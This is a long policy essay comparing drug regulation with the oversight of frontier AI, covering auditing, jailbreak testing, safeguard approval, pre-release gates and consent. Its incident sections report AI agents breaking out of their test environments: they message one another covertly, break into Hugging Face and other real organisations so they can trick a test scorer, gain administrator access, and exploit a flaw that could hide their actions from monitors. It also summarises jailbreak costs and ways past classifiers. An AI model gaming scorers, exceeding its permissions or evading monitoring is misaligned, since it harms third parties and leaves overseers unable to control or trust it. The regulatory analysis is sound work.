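The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington, published two proposals in the autumn of 2026 that address parts of this. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published in October, points out that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard for a covered model and to decide which models meet it, and that nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. The memo proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The memo also recommends that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners"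 that get early access to models.

This would be fairly cheap and quick, and would probably improve the classified tests. It would add less to public knowledge, because much of the assessors' work would presumably stay classified too.

The other proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), came out in late September and is more ambitious. A federal body would accredit private auditors and assign them to audits, so that developers could no longer pick lenient ones. It would pay the auditors from fees that developers opt into. AI Now's report on the FDA gives a reason for caution about this funding. Drug companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's reviewing, and AI Now thinks this gives the industry leverage over the agency. An opt-in fee might give developers even more leverage, since they could threaten to leave.

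In 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues published good evidence for assigning auditors, from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. The researchers assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and re-checked a sample of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

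The experiment worked partly because the researchers could re-measure the smoke. Even an honest AI auditor with no ties to the developer could report a score from a benchmark with faulty questions. The clearinghouse's accreditation rules could help by requiring auditors to check their test sets for errors, state how uncertain their results are and keep full records of what the model did, so that another team could repeat the work.

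## Deliberate misuse

Some users of a general-purpose AI model want it to do harm, a problem that drug trials mostly avoid and that better benchmarks and independent auditors would not solve. A patient in a trial wants to get well and usually follows the instructions, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack will rephrase a refused request, open a second account or try another company's model. A trial estimates a drug's average effect on people like those in the sample, whereas a misuse assessment has to estimate how much the most capable hostile user could achieve after studying the safeguards.

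### Why random samples miss attackers

If one in 100,000 phrasings of a dangerous request gets past a model's safeguards, a tester who tries 1,000 phrasings at random has about a 99% chance of seeing no failures. In a drug trial, finding no cases of a side effect that rare would be reassuring, because future patients would face the same small risk. But attackers search for a phrasing that works instead of choosing at random, and once they find one, they keep using it.

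FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measured how much expert guidance helps in the search for jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. It built attacks from more than 60 published techniques and called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyberattacks or chemical weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that about 6% of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on xAI's Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of 500 expert-guided attacks. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. Neither method produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

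### Measuring the attacker's effort

Testers therefore pay experts to attack the safeguards and record how long they take. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with two systems released six months apart. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in ten minutes on one system and in more than seven hours on the other. They eventually got past the safeguards of every system they had tested, so a good result means only that the safeguards take a long time to defeat. The developer's investment in defences seemed to matter most, and more capable models were not clearly harder to attack.

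FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using its tools could find a universal jailbreak for $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but would need more than $14,000 on the other two models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that these figures assume a low-effort attacker. New attack methods can also quickly make such estimates out of date. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

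Whether seven hours or $14,000 is enough depends on who is attacking and what they would gain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate harm from the effort an attack requires. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.) Experts estimate how many people attempt a certain kind of large-scale harm each year, how long they persist and how likely they are to succeed. The expected harm per year is *a × P × D*, where *a* is the number of attempts, *P* is the average chance that an attempt succeeds and *D* is the damage from each success. The developer calculates this with and without the safeguarded model, and the difference is the harm the model adds.

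Safeguards reduce harm from deliberate misuse by slowing attackers down. Suppose someone with an unprotected model would have a 5% chance of success after ten weeks, and getting the same requests past the safeguards would take six more weeks. With the protected model, that person would reach a 5% chance only after 16 weeks, and many people would have given up by then.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it can't estimate what a skilled group or a government could do. And it works badly for harms that require only a few answers from the AI model, because the attacker wouldn't have to evade the safeguards for long.

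The measured benefit of using a model rather than none also depends on the surrogate endpoint. In an AISI study, non-experts who used AI to write plans for a virology experiment had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as people who had only the internet. Hong and colleagues found a much smaller and less certain benefit from AI when beginners had to do the laboratory work.

### Drugs that people want to misuse

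Opioids are the hardest case for the contrast between drugs and AI, because regulators know that some people will misuse them. If a new drug affects the brain in ways that might lead people to misuse it, the FDA expects the company to assess its abuse potential before approval. In a typical study, researchers recruit recreational users of similar drugs. Each participant takes the new drug, a placebo and a known drug of abuse on different days, without knowing which is which, and rates how much they like each one. The participants resemble likely misusers, but the result is still an average, and they take the drug as the researchers give it.

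The findings help the government decide how tightly to control the drug under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. The health department, relying largely on the FDA, makes a recommendation based on eight factors, including the drug's pharmacology, how people abuse it and whether it causes dependence. The Drug Enforcement Administration then places the drug in one of five schedules. Heroin is in Schedule I, for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Oxycodone, the opioid in OxyContin, is in Schedule II, so patients need a new prescription each time and the government caps how much companies can make. AI developers do something similar when they offer a less restricted model only to vetted customers.

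A drug company can also make the product itself harder to misuse. Abuse-deterrent formulations are tablets or capsules designed to resist tampering or to make it less rewarding. In 2015 guidance, the FDA asks companies to have laboratory staff try to defeat these formulations, which is a form of expert attack testing. Laboratory tests can't show what users will do, as *Monitoring of Internet Forums to Evaluate Reactions* points out. That study followed online discussions among drug users after one such product came out. Similarly, Clymer and colleagues want AI testers to watch social media and black markets for new jailbreaks.

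### The OxyContin reformulation

The original OxyContin tablets, sold from 1996, each released a large dose of oxycodone over about 12 hours. The FDA let Purdue Pharma state on the first label that slow release was believed to reduce the potential for abuse. But users found that crushing a tablet released the whole dose at once. The trials had measured pain relief in patients who swallowed the tablets as instructed.

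In August 2010 Purdue replaced the tablet with one that was hard to crush or dissolve. *Purdue’s development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, an analysis of industry documents, finds that company officials worried about the FDA's growing caution. Regulation therefore seems to have been part of the reason for the change. In 2013 the FDA allowed Purdue to claim that the new tablet should reduce snorting and injecting. *Protocol*, the published plan for a study of overdoses in one health system, notes that people could still abuse it, including by swallowing it.

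The change worked by narrow measures. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* cites evidence that reports to poison centres, overdose deaths and recent use involving this type of oxycodone all fell. It also notes that most opioid deaths in Canada didn't involve snorting or injecting pills, so a tamper-resistant tablet could have prevented only some of them.

Many users switched to other drugs. In 2012 Theodore Cicero and colleagues reported on interviews with 103 people who had abused both versions of OxyContin. About a quarter had found a way to defeat the new tablet's tamper resistance, and two thirds had switched to another opioid, most often heroin. *Opioids and Chronic Pain*, a review of the clinical evidence, cites research that found heroin deaths rose most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. The economists William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power estimated in 2019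 that the reformulation led to one heroin death for each opioid death it prevented, so it did not lower the combined death rate.

Comparing states only partly separates the effect of the new tablet from the effects of other national changes. Authorities were also closing clinics that prescribed opioids freely, and doctors were prescribing less. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, a study of West Virginia, treats these changes and the reformulation together as possible reasons why users moved to heroin and fentanyl. Some of the shift would probably have happened without the new tablet.

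Some people switched to heroin after OxyContin was reformulated, so data on OxyContin alone made the change look more successful than it was. Similarly, an AI developer's count of blocked dangerous requests doesn't show whether the people it refused went to a less protected model. The cases differ in that heroin was more dangerous than OxyContin, while an attacker refused by the best model may have to use a weaker one. AISI therefore argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can give defenders time to prepare, which it calls an "adaptation buffer". The benefit is smaller if a poorly protected model is nearly as capable.

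### Shared bypasses and shared abilities

People can share instructions for tampering with a tablet, but each reader still has to get the tablets. A jailbreak posted online can work immediately for everyone with an account. The developer of a hosted model can also fix the flaw for everyone at once, which Purdue couldn't do for tablets it had already sold. But anyone who downloads open weights can remove their safeguards.

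Misusing a model can also harm far more people than misusing a drug. Opioid misuse mostly injures the person taking the drug, though others suffer too. One person with a capable model might shut down a hospital's computers or, in the worst case, start an epidemic. If a single user can cause most of the harm, the average harm per user in a test is a very poor measure of the danger.

Blocking attackers without also blocking defenders is hard, because a security engineer looking for flaws in a program needs the same answer as a thief who plans to exploit them. Opioids also have good and bad uses, but a doctor can examine the patient before prescribing them. A model usually receives only the request and whatever the user says about it.

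In June 2026 Anthropic handled this by releasing one underlying model as two products. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, and Fable 5, with much stronger ones, went to the public. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. After Amazon researchers reported a way past them, the company trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often.

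AISI found that jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology, partly because some safeguards are built for only one kind of misuse. It adds that misuse may be easier to block without hindering useful work when fewer legitimate uses resemble it. A regulator might therefore accept strict filters for biological weapons but need vetted access for cybersecurity.

### Approving the safeguards with the model

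A regulator could approve a model on the condition that it is used with particular safeguards, as has been done with drugs. When the FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, it required patient registration, contraception and pregnancy tests, without which the drug would have been too dangerous to sell.

For AI, the regulator would need to know what the model can do without safeguards, how hard the safeguards are to defeat, and how much an attacker who defeated them would gain. Government testers have so far tended to publish these findings separately. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a simulated company network in every completed run (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and AISI didn't measure how much the models would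 help a human attacker. The result is a strong reason to want good safeguards, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's are good enough.

Anthropic says that researchers at the US Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, tested both the old and new versions of Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But Anthropic had worked closely with the government on the new classifier, so the centre was partly judging a fix the government had helped make. An approving agency would need to separate testing safeguards from helping to develop them. Anthropic has since promised to give government partners early access to future models and their safeguards, which would let them test the two together before a broad release.

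GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way a model is offered instead of once per model. Under that approach, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would need separate approvals even though they share an underlying model. The paper also recommends that developers report how often their safeguards block harmless requests. Anthropic has published a list of the cyber harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. A regulator could use such a list rather like a drug label, to specify what it had approved the safeguards to do.

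Each new version would need fresh tests, because safeguards can get worse as models improve. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's November disclosure that it had adjusted GPT-6.2's refusal boundaries after finding that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks.

### When the safeguards fail

Experts have defeated so many safeguards that an approval should include a plan for what to do when they fail. Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification". They propose that developers keep attacking their own safeguards after release and, if the estimated harm is on course to exceed an agreed limit, strengthen them or restrict access within a month. In their example simulation, harm passes the limit about three months after the safeguards collapse, so a month is fast enough, but it would be much too slow for an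 attack that takes days.

The response should also depend on how serious the failure is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the scale scores how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. The gain in ability counts most. The draft is open for comment until 21 December, and the group advises against relying on it yet.

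Measuring how much a model adds to attackers' existing tools makes sense for deciding which faults to fix first. SecurityBrief UK reported that under Anthropic's earlier draft of such a scale, a model that found the Log4Shell software flaw before its public disclosure would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it now would not help them because ordinary scanners already do. As a legal standard, this measure could let danger accumulate in small steps, because each new model becomes one of the existing tools against which the next is judged. A regulator would therefore need a fixed comparison like the one in device law.

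Developers and governments also need to agree on the severity scale in advance. Anthropic argued that the Fable 5 bypass revealed nothing that weaker models couldn't do. The government thought it serious enough to impose export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend the model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted later that month that the severity was still contested. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who find such faults face inconsistent reporting channels, non-disclosure agreements and companies with a motive to play down the findings. A regulator could receive the reports itself and protect the people who make them.

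The maker of another opioid, Opana ER, reformulated it to resist crushing, but the safeguard failed when users moved from snorting the drug to injecting it. In 2017 the FDA asked the company to take it off the market, basing the decision on how people were actually misusing it. An AI regulator could respond to a failed safeguard in stages, allowing a quick repair for a minor fault, limiting the dangerous abilities to vetted users after a serious one, and withdrawing approval if the developer couldn't fix it. It would also have to hold comparable models to the same minimum standard, since repairing one does little good if attackers can get the same help from another.

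## Models that act on their own, and harm before release

An experimental drug does no harm while it sits in a warehouse. If the FDA refuses to approve it, the company can't sell it and has little other use for it, so the agency controls nearly all the danger outside clinical trials by controlling sales. An AI model, however, can do harm without being sold. In 2026, several models attacked real organisations during tests without being asked to.

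Theft is one way a model can cause harm before release. While stealing a case of pills gives the thief only those pills, copying a model's weights gives the thief the whole product, whether or not a regulator has approved it.

A developer can also still use a refused model internally to write software or help build the next model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers the second use risky enough to regulate. In November he proposed that developers should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable successor, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

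### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident mainly involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to May, when the company was training new models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but some began leaving notes for one another in an internal system that supplied software packages, and some used the same system to reach the internet.

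In July OpenAI ran the model on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents that were stuck started looking for answers on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion.

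METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason for joining, according to the agents' written reasoning, was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Other agents wrote that the intrusion was unethical and stayed out of it. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's safeguards or its repairs, so their findings are not evidence that either works.

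OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The tests should have taken place in sealed, fictional networks, but a configuration mistake had left them with internet access. One of the three models was an internal research prototype. Six runs were affected, or about one in 23,500, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and that the earliest incidents date to April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found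 all three incidents by the next day, so the oldest had gone unnoticed for about three months.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem the same week. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, with 19 such actions in total. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out, so they hadn't escaped from anything. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The attempts failed and caused no harm that AISI knows of, according to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026).

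The damage in all three cases seems to have been modest. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned after the first two disclosures that they did not establish an industry pattern, but that view is harder to maintain now. In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

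### One model with different permissions

After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise computer infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt. This is only one test, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its commercial product is safer than its laboratory setup. But a difference that large means a regulator could learn very little about an agent's risk from the weights alone.

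The harm an agent does depends on what it tries to do and what it can reach. If a chatbot suggests a command that would delete a company's customer records, someone still has to run it, but an agent with an administrator's password can delete the records before anyone reads the command. An agent's permissions determine which files it can open, which programs it can run, which accounts it can use and which networks it can contact. The harm also depends on how much time the agent gets. In the July tests, some agents that spent more effort on reasoning tried increasingly risky strategies.

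Permissions don't fully explain the unsanctioned actions. AISI tested seven models on its challenge, and of the 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that neither model was on sale in the configuration AISI tested. Approval of a model in one configuration would therefore be little evidence of how it behaves in another.

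Propofol, an anaesthetic, is routine in an operating theatre but can kill someone who takes it at home. The FDA can restrict a dangerous drug to hospitals or certified clinics, and an AI approval could likewise specify which permissions a model may have. OpenAI has adopted a version of this internally. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. A model first works in sealed research environments, then does practical work for employees, and finally goes to customers. It needs a safety review to move to the next stage. OpenAI also now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

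Unlike propofol, an AI agent can sometimes get around the restrictions on its use. OpenAI's agents started without permission to use the internet and ended with administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. An approval for use without internet access would be only as effective as the barrier that enforces it. Outside the laboratory, that barrier may be a setting that a customer can change in a minute, perhaps to let the agent answer email, with nobody controlling access as a hospital pharmacist does.

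### Why approval before sale comes too late

OpenAI would never have applied to sell the model behind the Hugging Face attack, so a regulator that controlled only sales would not have reviewed it. The same is probably true of Anthropic's research prototype. Even when a developer does intend to sell a model, the evidence in its application would come from tests like these, so some of the danger would have passed before the regulator began its review.

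AISI's case adds a difficulty because customers could already use both models in more restricted forms, and the harm could have come from the testing. An approval system would lead to more tests with the safeguards off, some of them in the regulator's own laboratories. The regulator would have to hold those laboratories to the same containment rules as the developers.

Existing rules only partly cover this stage. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. The framework covers models the company has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. The American executive order of June provides only for voluntary access to models before release. Legislation in Congress has largely stalled, though that could change when the Democrats take control of both chambers in January, according to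 *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

### Drug law's earlier gate

Drug law once had the same gap. Thalidomide reached roughly 20,000 American patients even though the FDA did not approve it in the early 1960s, an outcome Americans often remember as a success. The company that wanted to sell it had already given the tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental drug, which the law allowed without the FDA's permission, and the doctors passed them on to patients. Some of the women were pregnant, and some of their babies were born with the drug's characteristic defects. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA authority over human trials as well as sales.

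If the FDA objects to an investigational application during the 30-day review, it imposes a clinical hold, and the trial can't start. It can do this if the trial would expose participants to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the researchers aren't qualified, or if the application lacks the information needed to judge the danger. The agency can also impose a hold after a trial has begun. No new participants may then receive the drug, and those already taking it must normally stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

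In January 2000, for example, the FDA halted the gene therapy trials at a University of Pennsylvania institute after Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in one of them. It found that the researchers had failed to promptly report serious liver reactions in earlier participants.

If an AI regulator with these powers had reviewed OpenAI's research in the spring of 2026, it would probably have let the work go ahead. The application would have described isolated virtual computers that the company had tested and believed secure, and the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody had known about. A good reviewer might have asked why the monitors that read models' written reasoning did not cover these cyber evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, although the company improved them using what it learned from the incident.

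The power to stop work already under way might have helped more. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know what the agents had been doing, and the evaluations resumed. If OpenAI had been required to report the first signs, a regulator would have had time to impose a hold.

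### Where an AI gate should stand

OpenAI has since come close to asking for an early gate. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI treats that as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

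For an investigational application, a drug company has to satisfy the FDA and an ethics board. OpenAI, by contrast, is developing the framework itself, and the bodies that may check its safety decisions are an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board.

A developer starting a large training run also has weaker evidence than a company starting a drug trial, which has results from animals. The developer has results from smaller runs, but some abilities appear only in larger models. OpenAI sensibly used smaller runs as evidence in August, while its largest planned run was on hold.

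Drug companies can do chemistry and test compounds in animals without the FDA's permission, but they need it when people first face the risk. For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably the point at which a model starts learning to act with tools, which is roughly where OpenAI would put its gate. But pre-training alone can already produce weights worth stealing, so a regulator worried about theft would need to check the developer's security before pre-training begins.

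Amodei's proposal would cover models before release. He wants mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and independent testing backed by government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Representative Greg Casar, who is sponsoring a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, wrote in a post quoted in the article that laws are better than blog posts. Any approval requirement assumes that some of these systems can be safe enough to build, and Casar rejects that assumption.

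### Whether a regulator could see the work

Clinical trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals and patients, and frontier training runs are hard to hide because they need large data centres. A regulator could require data-centre operators to report any customer that uses more than a set amount of computing power, and could inspect the centres that developers own.

The regulator would learn from this that a large run was taking place, but little about what happened in it. It couldn't tell from the amount of computing power whether agents had internet access or were leaving one another notes. Testing a finished model also takes far less computing power than training it, so tests like Anthropic's and AISI's could fall below a threshold high enough to single out frontier training runs. In a drug trial, doctors outside the company see the patients, and the patients can complain if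 something goes wrong, but a training run has no comparable witnesses.

Outsiders would have to work inside the company to fill that role. Amodei wants the law to require independent evaluators with "employee-like access". Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reported in October that OpenAI had told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. The pilot suggests that outside evaluators can find faults a data-centre inspector would not see, provided the developer can't restrict what they look at.

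### What gating research costs

The main objection to requiring approval early is that it would slow research more than requiring approval at the point of sale. Developers release a few major models a year but run a great many experiments, most of which never become products. Researchers often need one result before they can design the next experiment, so the delays would add up. The requirement would also delay some experiments meant to make models safer.

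In response to the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In mid-August, OpenAI said that a significant number of workloads were still paused and that it was moving safety research to the secure systems first, which suggests that the pause had interrupted some of that research too. Waiting for a regulator's decision could add to the delay and expense of making the work safe.

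A review wouldn't always add much delay. In November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, although no incident had prompted the decision, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). A 30-day review during those six weeks would not have lengthened the delay.

Drug law also makes the first check before human trials fairly easy to pass. The company has to show only that a trial is reasonably safe to run, and the trial can begin if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days. Once an application is in effect, the company can usually start further trials under it without waiting another 30 days, as long as it sends the FDA the plans and an ethics board agrees. An AI regulator could similarly approve a research environment, including its isolation and monitoring, and let the developer run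 experiments freely inside it. The developer would apply again before giving its models wider permissions or starting a much larger run.

A rule that lets work begin unless the regulator objects is safe only if someone has read the application. If the American government's small AI testing centre had 30 days to object to each frontier training run, many runs would probably go ahead because its staff had run out of time to review them.

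## Consent and harm to third parties

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. A drug company, by contrast, must get people's consent before it tests a drug on them, and consent is a large part of what makes dangerous medicines acceptable. Chemotherapy can kill a patient, but it may also save their life. It would be wrong to force such a risk on anyone, but patients may accept it when a doctor has explained the danger and advised them, and they are free to refuse.

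### How drug law protects consent

The eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* contains the federal consent rules for drug trials. With a few exceptions, researchers may not enrol anyone without legally effective consent from that person or a legal representative. They must explain the trial in language the person understands, allow enough time for a decision and keep pressure to a minimum. The consent form may not include a waiver of the participant's right to sue for negligence. *Elements of Informed Consent* summarizes what researchers must disclose, including the foreseeable risks, the benefits a participant can reasonably expect and any other treatments that might be better.

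Consent becomes less formal once a drug is on sale. Patients rarely sign anything for an ordinary prescription. They rely on the label and on their doctor. State law generally requires the doctor to explain the serious risks.

A person whose heart has just stopped cannot consent to a trial of a new resuscitation drug, and there may be no time to find a relative. The federal rules allow such a trial without consent only if existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory and the participants could benefit. The researchers must also consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place, tell those communities about the plans and risks beforehand, disclose the results afterwards and set up an independent committee to monitor the data. This exception may be the most useful part of the consent rules for AI, because it covers people who cannot be asked for consent.

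Another exception gives some weight to third parties. The president can waive soldiers' consent to an experimental drug for up to a year at a time, and one condition is that refusals could endanger other troops.

### Users and bystanders

People who use a chatbot accept some risk of ordinary errors, such as a wrong date or a bad recipe. Their consent is weaker than a trial participant's. Few people read the terms of service, which often limit the developer's liability, and an employee may have to use whatever AI system the employer has bought. The developer also can't warn users about faults it hasn't found, such as GPT-4o's flattery. Still, users generally know that chatbots make mistakes, and most can check an answer or stop using the product.

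None of this helps someone who never interacts with the model. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because her doctors can't see her records. Refusing to use AI would not have protected her, and it would not protect someone who catches a disease engineered with a model's help.

The conditions that justify risky medicines apply very differently to these groups:

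| | Patient taking a drug | User facing ordinary errors | Bystander facing an attack or epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands to benefit | Yes, directly | Yes, directly | Perhaps, indirectly |
| Knows the risk | Yes, from a doctor and the label | In general terms | Rarely |
| Can refuse | Usually | Usually | No |
| Has professional advice | Yes | Rarely | No |

Bystanders may well benefit from a general-purpose model. It could help researchers find a drug that a hospital patient needs, or help programmers repair software that criminals have exploited. But nobody asked the patient whether those gains were worth the danger, and the people who signed up for the model could not consent on her behalf.

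### Drugs that affect other people

Medicine has a version of this problem because some drugs harm people who never took them. In *Drugs' Other Side-Effects* (2019), the law professor Craig Konnoth argues that the FDA systematically regulates only a drug's direct physiological effects on the person who takes it. The agency considers other harms case by case, often after Congress or political pressure forces it to, and doesn't explain why it considers them for some drugs and not others.

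In 2009, for example, the FDA learned that children were suffering serious side effects after touching adults who had applied testosterone gel, so it required a prominent warning and clearer instructions for users. This was the first time it had imposed a risk programme solely to protect someone other than the patient, according to the National Academies' *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017), which the FDA had requested.

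Antibiotics spread harm much further. Each use favours bacteria that can survive the drug, so a prescription that helps one patient can make infections harder to treat in people the prescribing doctor will never meet. To limit unnecessary use, the FDA has since 2003 required labels to tell doctors, in at least four places, to prescribe antibiotics only when they strongly suspect a bacterial infection. In 1977 it also announced plans to withdraw approval for some uses of penicillin and tetracycline in livestock, but it struggled for decades to prove that those uses endangered people. In 2003 it instead told companies applying to sell new antibiotics for animals to show a "reasonable certainty of no harm to human health".

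Harm to outsiders is also hard to predict. Darrow and Powers (2025) cite an official estimate that links drug-resistant microbes to 35,000 American deaths a year. They also note that forecasts from models about a decade earlier, of a fourteen-fold rise in deaths worldwide to 10 million by 2050, have not come true so far.

A live vaccine can protect or harm people who never consented to it. The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened virus that vaccinated children pass to people around them. Some of those people gain immunity, but in rare cases the virus regains its strength and causes paralysis. In the 1980s and 1990s the vaccine paralysed about eight people a year in the United States, including some who had only been in contact with a vaccinated child. The benefits outweighed this harm while polio was common. Once the wild virus had stopped spreading in the country, the vaccine caused nearly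 all the remaining cases, and in 2000 the United States switched to an injected vaccine that can't spread.

A fetus can't consent, and the mother may not yet know she is pregnant. Isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne, causes serious birth defects. The FDA has kept it on sale because it works very well, but requires pregnancy tests and precautions against pregnancy, much as it did when it approved thalidomide.

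In 2016 the FDA planned to revise how it weighs the benefits and risks of opioids to include the danger to "others who obtain them", and it asked the National Academies for advice. Their committee urged it to count a new opioid's likely effects on families, communities, illegal markets and the use of other opioids. In the committee's deliberately extreme example, approving an opioid expected to cause 500 overdose deaths a year might be excellent policy if it reduced deaths from other opioids by 5,000.

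Zettler, Riley and Kesselheim (2018) argued in *Implementing a Public Health Perspective in FDA Drug Regulation* that existing law already lets the FDA take this wider view. The agency now says that its opioid decisions consider the risks "for both patients and others", and cites its request to withdraw Opana ER as an example. CSPI, a consumer advocacy group, suggests in *FDA proposes using a public-health lens when considering new product approvals* that the agency could extend the approach to antibiotics and vaccines.

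Konnoth mostly leaves opioids out of his analysis because he thinks addiction doesn't involve third parties. That seems too narrow, since stolen or resold pills reach people no doctor has advised, and small children sometimes swallow a parent's medicine.

In most of these cases the FDA kept the drug on sale and tried to protect other people by influencing the patient or the doctor. That can work because patients usually don't want to hurt anyone. A father who uses testosterone gel, for example, doesn't want to harm his children. Someone who uses an AI model to plan an attack will ignore a warning label, so an AI regulator would have to focus much more on the developer, by requiring safeguards, restricting access or refusing approval.

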